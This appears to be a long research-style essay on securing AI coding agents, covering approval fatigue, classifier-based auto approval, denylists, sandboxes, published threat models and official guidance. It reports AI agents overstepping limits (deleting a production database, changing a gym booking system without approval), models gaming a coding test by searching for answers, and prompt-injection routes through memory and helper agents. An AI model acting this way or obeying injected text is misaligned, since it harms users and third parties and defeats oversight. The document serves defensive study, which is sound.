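In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

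A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that developers call approval fatigue. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, but the result is still far from dependable protection.

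Developers describe similar habits in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the survey can't show what causes careless approval. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what an agent has changed, did tend to review risky actions more closely.

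*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. Prompts usually show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

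Asking more often can even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every routine question uses up attention that a dangerous one will need. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share shown to the user × share the user refuses

A tool that asks for approval of every action shows the user all the dangerous ones, but a tired user refuses only 5% of them. A tool that seldom asks has a fresher user, who refuses 17% of the dangerous actions shown. The second tool therefore stops more dangerous actions in total if it asks about at least 30% of them.

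Anthropic reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have compromised by letting it work and stepping in when it goes off course. This requires them to notice in time, which is harder with several agents running at once and sometimes impossible. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased PocketOS's production database and backup, reportedly in nine seconds.

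### A model as the approver

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model makes most of the approval decisions that Claude Code used to leave to the user. Claude Code can read files and edit them inside the project folder without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands, generally go to the second model, a classifier that allows or blocks each one. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This makes it less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or planted text. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

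In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and caught 83% of real overeager ones. The second figure comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 70% and 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it forcibly overwrite the project's history. The classifier is therefore weakest at judging what the user meant, which is the main reason for asking a person.

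An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, focused on this weakness by using 128 requests that left the target, scale or risk of the work unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Some of the misses were file edits that the classifier never received, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did receive. These rates would be lower on clearer requests.

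In the study with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them, far more than the human testers did. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the study didn't test the one advantage a person has over the classifier, which is knowing what the user wants.

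Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, even if the user asks. This addresses the problem in the February phishing exercise, where the harmful request came from the user.

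### Rules written in advance

Users can also answer some approval questions in advance by writing rules. A common type is a denylist, which names commands the agent may not run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Most of these lists therefore forbid particular commands without reliably preventing the effects they were meant to stop.

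Rules that allow commands tend to be too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and frequent prompts had probably encouraged users to do this.

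Yan tested rules based on an action's consequences rather than on specific commands. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually. A second group had a model that approved routine actions and referred the rest to them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

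The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the second 53.9% and the third only about 40%. The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but it suggests that rules won't save much attention if people mostly use them to postpone the decision.

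Yan's first group did much better than Anthropic's testers, even though they weren't software professionals. The prompts described effects in plain language and the sessions were short. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had more reason to be alert than in normal use. They still made serious mistakes. About a third approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked the agent to do. Not all their approvals were mistakes, though. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help.

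### How many people use a sandbox?

Many users rely on approval instead of a sandbox. Before building his microVM sandbox, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never done so. He recruited respondents from his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and he treats the survey as informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the share who use a sandbox may well be lower among ordinary developers.

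Most of those who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found sharing files with the host hard or slow. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

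A developer who skips the sandbox because of these inconveniences loses a barrier and also has more prompts to review, which is tiring. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. At that rate, a session with 100 prompts would have only 16, well short of the 50 after which Anthropic's testers refused so little.

### What isolation hides from supervisors

A stronger sandbox can make other kinds of supervision harder. When Cowork's virtual machine ran on the user's computer, it hid the agent from the customer's security software. Event logs retrieved afterwards can't stop an agent mid-task. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss this with customers early, because some must monitor their computers to comply with security rules.

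Other products have similar gaps. Prasakis's sandbox doesn't yet log the agent's file activity or the outside addresses it contacts, and of the sandboxes he compared, only Docker's showed which domains the agent had looked up. Even where records exist, few people may read them. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

Using a weaker sandbox to gain visibility would usually be a bad choice. A credential broker or a monitor like Commey's already runs outside the agent's reach and handles its requests, so it can send the company's security team a live record of them. That record would omit anything that happens entirely inside the virtual machine, but it would include requests that affect anything outside it, provided they all have to go through the broker or monitor.

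### Where a person's attention is worth most

Developers already give some of an agent's requests more thought than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans for poor engineering, but a plan is also easier to compare with what they wanted than a single permission request is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

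Approval therefore seems most useful for the few actions that are hard to undo and whose value depends on the user's purpose, such as deleting the shop's old database. The prompt should show what will be lost, and the approval should cover only that object, as in Commey's system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes holding file changes in a staging area and keeping snapshots, so that the user can review the result and reverse mistakes. This would make many prompts unnecessary, though it can't undo a sent email or a leaked key.

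The online shop gives a rough idea of what asking the developer to approve every action is worth. With the narrow cloud key, a misled or mistaken agent costs the developer an expected 2,000 dollars a year. If approval stopped 13.6% of that loss, it would save about 270 dollars. If each of the year's 50 tasks produced 20 prompts, and each prompt took 8 seconds to answer, roughly the pace in Yan's study, the developer would spend just over two hours a year on them, not counting the interruptions, which makes approval barely worthwhile. Auto mode would save about 1,780 dollars if its rate for clearly dangerous commands applied, but only about 380 if its rate for ambiguous requests did. A well-placed question to the developer could therefore add the most when a request is ambiguous.

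People without technical training shouldn't have to approve shell commands, as Anthropic concluded when it designed Cowork. Yan's results suggest that they can make useful decisions about spending, sending and deleting if the prompt explains what the action will do. But they approve too many unrequested actions to rely on approval alone, so a sandbox still has to limit the damage from a wrong decision.

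A study of what approval adds would need developers working on their own projects, in sessions long enough to cause fatigue. The researchers would occasionally insert a plausible but unwanted action and intercept it before it ran. One group would approve or reject every action themselves, and a second would rely on an automatic approver. A third would use the same approver but decide on each irreversible action themselves after getting a plain description of it. About 100 planted actions per group would be enough to detect an increase from 14% to 30% in the share stopped. The researchers would also have to measure how many useful actions each group blocked and how much time it spent on prompts. The developers would have to say afterwards which of the actions the agent took on its own initiative they had wanted, because the researchers couldn't know.

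## What published threat models for agents include and omit

A developer who relies on a sandbox, a narrow key or an approval prompt needs to know which dangers its designers considered. Designers set these out in a threat model, and a complete one has five parts. In the online shop, the assets include the source code, the cloud key, customers' details and the files on the developer's laptop. The adversaries might be a stranger who files a bug report, a dishonest colleague or the agent itself. The trusted parts are those the developer assumes will work, such as the kernel. The boundaries are where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust, such as the folder that the microVM shares with the laptop. The exclusions are dangers the designers knowingly leave to others.

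If a threat model explicitly excludes a harm, developers at least know to look for another defence. An unmentioned harm is more worrying, because the threat model's designers may not have noticed it.

### Six threat models and one bug fix

The table applies six published threat models to the shop. The examples in the last two columns are judgements about what each model covers.

| Threat model | Possible source of harm | Trusted parts | Harm it names | Harm it leaves out |
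|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User, model or outside attacker | Not listed | The agent sends out the cloud key | The developer's editor runs a file the agent wrote |
| Prasakis | The agent, whatever the cause | Not listed | The agent damages the laptop or sends out the source code | The agent wrecks the shared project folder |
| Commey | Everything in the agent's cell, and files planted beforehand | Kernel, sandbox, broker, policy author, reviewer | The editor runs a file the agent wrote | Customers' details leave in permitted traffic |
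| Wang and Zheng | Code and data that an attacker has influenced | Kernel, Sandlock's supervisor, the software that runs the agent | The agent sends private data to a stranger | Code escapes through a kernel flaw |
| Cohen and colleagues | Untrusted input, and host programs that trust the agent's files | Not listed | The editor runs a file the agent wrote | Code escapes through a kernel flaw |
| Podala Narasimha | Injected text, hostile tools or code, a user with few permissions, honest mistakes | Kubernetes' control software, kernel, policy software, gateway, identity provider | The agent deletes the shop's servers | The editor runs a file the agent wrote |

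Anthropic sorts dangers by where they start. First, a user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice, carelessness or ignorance. Second, the model may do harm that nobody requested. Third, an outsider may attack through a tool, a file or the network. Anthropic places defences around the agent's environment, the model itself and the outside content it reads. Its engineers don't expect better models to end the second danger, because stronger models misread situations less often but are better at finding routes that no rule forbids. The engineers have seen Claude models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, for example.

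Prasakis draws two boundaries around SideKernel, his microVM sandbox. At the south boundary, towards the user's computer, he considers only harm from the agent to the computer. At the north boundary, towards the network, he considers harm in both directions. He aims to protect the host and its unshared files, prevent leaks of shared data and stop attacks on outsiders. An agent that ruins the shared project folder without sending anything out therefore crosses neither boundary, although the developer may lose a week's work.

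Commey is the most explicit about what an attacker might want. He names five goals:

- **Disclosure:** reading files outside the workspace, another agent's files, or sensitive files without approval.
- **Integrity:** changing such files, or the project's version-control data.
- **Execution:** running code that the policy forbids, including through a tool that runs after the session.
- **Exfiltration:** sending data to a destination that the policy does not allow.
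- **Authority:** posing as another agent, repeating an old request or misusing an approval.

In Commey's threat model, the attacker controls the whole cell, knows the policy and may have planted files in the project beforehand. Commey excludes kernel and sandbox escapes, covert channels and attempts to overload the broker, as well as files that developer tools would run without any action by the agent. That last exclusion would leave out the Claude Code flaws in which a project's settings took effect before the user agreed to trust it.

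Wang and Zheng start from the work instead of the attacker. They list five properties of what agents do on a developer's machine:

1. They run many short pieces of untrusted code.
2. They run beside the developer's editor, login keys and source code.
3. They need the network, but can also leak data through it.
4. Their tasks combine stages that deserve different amounts of trust.
5. They generate their actions as they go, so nobody can list them in advance.

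The fourth property fits the shop, whose agent can read private logs, reads a stranger's bug report and can post in public. This combination is known as the "lethal trifecta". Podala Narasimha credits Willison with popularising the idea and notes that Meta turned it into a rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Removing any one of the three from a session sharply limits what a successful injection can do. The developer could let one session read the logs without posting anything and another read the bug report without access to the logs. But Wang and Zheng point out that a legitimate step often needs all three, and a single sandbox can't separate them.

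Cohen and colleagues ask what untrusted input can reach the model, what the agent can write, which programs read those writes, and which of those programs run code outside the agent's policy. They call each point where one program accepts another's output a trust handoff. They also ask which controls are fixed rules and which depend on the model's behaviour. These questions would lead the shop's developer to examine the editor, the test machine and the live servers, which the other threat models mostly leave out of scope.

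### Is the user on the trusted side?

Commey trusts the person who writes the policy and the person who answers approval requests, and he excludes cases where a persuasive description leads a reviewer to approve something harmful. In a large company, security staff who never use the agent could fill both roles, but in the shop the developer fills both and also writes the agent's prompts. Anthropic tricked an employee in much the same position into launching a harmful prompt. A developer who adopts Commey's system alone would therefore have to be more careful than that employee, or would need rules that they can't override during a task.

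Other threat models treat some users as possible attackers. Podala Narasimha includes someone who may use an agent but tries to exceed their own permissions through it. His remedy is for each service to check both identities:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

This stops the classical confused deputy but not the leak of the cloud key, since the shop's developer already has all the permissions involved.

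*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and includes a compromised insider among five kinds of adversary. The insider may be dishonest, or an attacker may have taken over their account. Either way, they can approve a malicious change that colleagues hardly check. The shop has only one developer, so there is no colleague who could do this, but there is also nobody else to notice if an attacker takes over the developer's account.

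### Does the cause matter?

Prasakis plans for a fully hostile agent, whatever the cause, and Podala Narasimha is equally pessimistic about an agent that an attacker has misled. Both are right to assume the worst when designing a barrier, because one that keeps the agent out of the developer's private mail works regardless of why the agent tried to reach it.

The cause matters more for actions that the barrier has to allow. As in the phishing exercise, a model-level defence may miss an instruction from the user that it would have caught had it come from a stranger. Honest mistakes can also need different remedies. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting or resizing a service because each repair triggers the next. Every action is permitted and no secret leaks, so he recommends limiting the number of actions and the spending, and ensuring that people can review and reverse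 changes.

A worst-case model also doesn't estimate how often something will go wrong, which the shop's developer needs to know to decide whether a control is worth the tasks it interrupts. Anthropic's three categories are more useful here because someone can count phishing attempts, model errors and outside attacks separately. Prasakis's assumption is safer for designing the sandbox itself, since a designer who plans only for known causes may miss a new one.

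### Accounts on other people's machines

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, drew attention to a case that involved no attacker. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant got its user what they had asked for by making changes in a gym's booking system that the user hadn't approved. The changes let the user reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

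A threat model that covers only the user's computer and data would miss this harm, because the booking system and the other customer were outside its scope. Prasakis includes outsiders as targets of attacks that the agent launches from the sandbox, but it is less clear whether he would count a change to a waiting list. Commey's five goals cover where a request goes and whose authority it uses, but not what a permitted request changes in the system that receives it. *Airlock* excludes such harm outright.

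Podala Narasimha includes such harm because his agents manage remote systems. He puts one of his checks in the remote system itself, where Kubernetes' control software examines each change from an agent's account and rejects any that would delete a workload or scale it down to zero copies. The check works even if the agent bypasses its gateway and uses a stolen token. The shop's cloud provider could also reject deletions from an agent, provided the agent has its own identity.

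### What official bodies advise

The broadest official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agency published it in May with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They divide the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
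- **Design and configuration:** an organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which decision caused an outcome.

The agencies account for untrustworthy users. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, which makes it a confused deputy in the strict sense. The agencies treat prompt injection separately, as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and so avoid the confusion caused by using "confused deputy" more loosely.

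The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Giving the agent the developer's full cloud key for the bug fix would go against this advice. A key that only allows it to read logs might be acceptable if the logs contained no customers' details. The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, separating high-risk agents and denying agents write access to their logs. They discuss isolation briefly and don't choose between containers and virtual machines. For threat modelling, they refer organisations to two public catalogues of risks and attacks, the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS.

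In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The six agencies similarly want organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes.

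In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a separate NIST project to test how existing standards for logins and permissions could work for agents. They asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to record that it acts for a particular person, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. They also proposed tracking where an agent's data came from. Software development is one possible test case. They limited the initial project to organisations that control both their agents and the systems those agents reach, leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later.

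Interest was high. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, puts the number of formal responses at over 600. But the work is at an early stage. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre in charge, the centre has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback before it drafts a project description. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the original paper had "AI".)

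NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against five common practices: sharing a person's credentials with an agent, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts and relying too heavily on human approval. The shop's developer started with at least the first three. NIST's engineers recommend short-lived, narrow credentials that a service accepts only from the agent that received them, so that a thief couldn't use a stolen credential on another computer.

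An agent could still misuse its own token. One reader's comment below the NIST article objects that the agent's work may drift away from what the user originally permitted even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. NIST's proposal to track the sources of data addresses part of this problem, but the project has not yet shown how.

### Five gaps in the research

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi's July 2026 review of 39 papers, finds that researchers in neighbouring fields seldom test or cite one another's work. He sorts the papers into 17 categories and traces 14 of them to four recurring design faults, such as checking a permission once and never rechecking it. Isolation is among the three he doesn't trace to any of these faults, since a sandbox limits the damage whichever fault caused it. He also identifies five gaps.

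None of the review's five papers on isolation or six on access control compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Commey has since compared an allowlist with and without a command sandbox, and his results suggest that the two work better together. But he tested no microVM, and he wrote the attacks himself. In November, Jha and colleagues still listed shared benchmarks among the field's main needs.

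Designers also don't retest their defences against bypasses that are known to work on real rules. Rashidi argues that researchers could, with little effort, test access-control systems against the bypasses from ShellSieve, the automated tool used in the study of GitHub denylists. Commey's ten replays of disclosed incidents are a start on this kind of testing, though the sample is small.

A third gap in the threat models lies between two kinds of outdated check. In the first, a file or web page changes after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. In the second, an agent accepts a tool's description once and keeps trusting it after someone alters the tool or the description. The second problem arises with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Rashidi suggests that rechecking immediately before use could help with both. Commey applies this kind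 of principle to files, commands and approvals, but not to tool descriptions. Anthropic warns that a hosted tool can change at any time after a user approves it, and advises trying unreviewed tools on fake data.

The fourth gap is that designers assume somebody has written the right policy. Rashidi thinks mistakes in policies may cause at least as much real-world risk as failures to enforce them. He slightly overstates the lack of research, since Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO paper, which he covers, includes a test of one deliberately faulty contract. That test doesn't show how often people write bad contracts, however. Anthropic's finding that many Claude Code users have broad permission rules, and Yan's experiment with rules about spending and deletion, are closer to the research he wants.

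The last gap is unrequested actions, such as deleting a backup while tidying a folder. Rashidi proposes replaying recorded examples against systems like PORTICO to measure how many those systems would catch. Threat models have made some progress, as both Podala Narasimha and the six government agencies include harm without an attacker. There has been less progress in measuring enforcement. For example, all 74 of Commey's tests assume an attacker.

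Rashidi infers these gaps mainly from missing citations and comparisons, and he acknowledges that his search may have missed relevant papers. Eight of his 17 categories contain only one paper each. Jha and colleagues drew on many more studies and reached a compatible conclusion, that most defences address single threats and rely on a model's judgement.

### Memory and messages from other agents

Many agents now keep notes, instructions and unfinished work between sessions. Anthropic warns that if an injected instruction gets into any of this material, the agent reloads it every time it starts. Jha and colleagues cite an attack called spAIware, in which a poisoned memory kept leaking data in later sessions. Even poisoned text that contains no instruction can do harm, since a plausible but insecure code example can lead an agent to repeat the same mistake throughout a project.

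This weakens defences that depend on a session ending. Suppose the shop's agent saves a harmful note during its tenth task of the year, and each of the 40 remaining tasks has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of acting on it. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The same model reading the same note will probably behave similarly each time, so the tasks are not fully independent and the true figure could be lower. Short-lived tokens don't help much, because each new session gets a fresh token along with the old note. Deleting the sandbox after each task would remove a note stored there, but it would also remove the memory that makes the agent more useful next time.

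Jha and colleagues found that existing defences filter memories only when the agent writes them and never re-evaluate them once stored. They also found no mechanism for verifying an agent's memory or rolling it back. If the memories are ordinary files in the project, version control can restore an earlier copy, but the developer still has to discover which memory was bad. A record of where each memory came from, like the one Cohen and colleagues recommend for files, would make the bad one easier to find.

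Trust between agents creates a similar problem. A main agent can send a helper to read the bug report and return only a few facts, which keeps the stranger's text away from the main agent. But Anthropic points out that if the main agent trusts the helper's answer more than the original report, an attacker can use the helper to pass on an instruction. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, other agents come to rely on a procurement agent and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and inherits that agent's excessive privileges.

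Podala Narasimha groups a rogue agent that impersonates a trusted one with an agent that relays injected instructions, but the two problems need different defences. Cryptographic identities can expose the impostor, but the relayed message comes from a real agent with a valid identity, so the recipient also needs to know what that agent had read. In the shop, an answer based on a stranger's bug report should remain as untrusted as the report, however many agents have summarised it.
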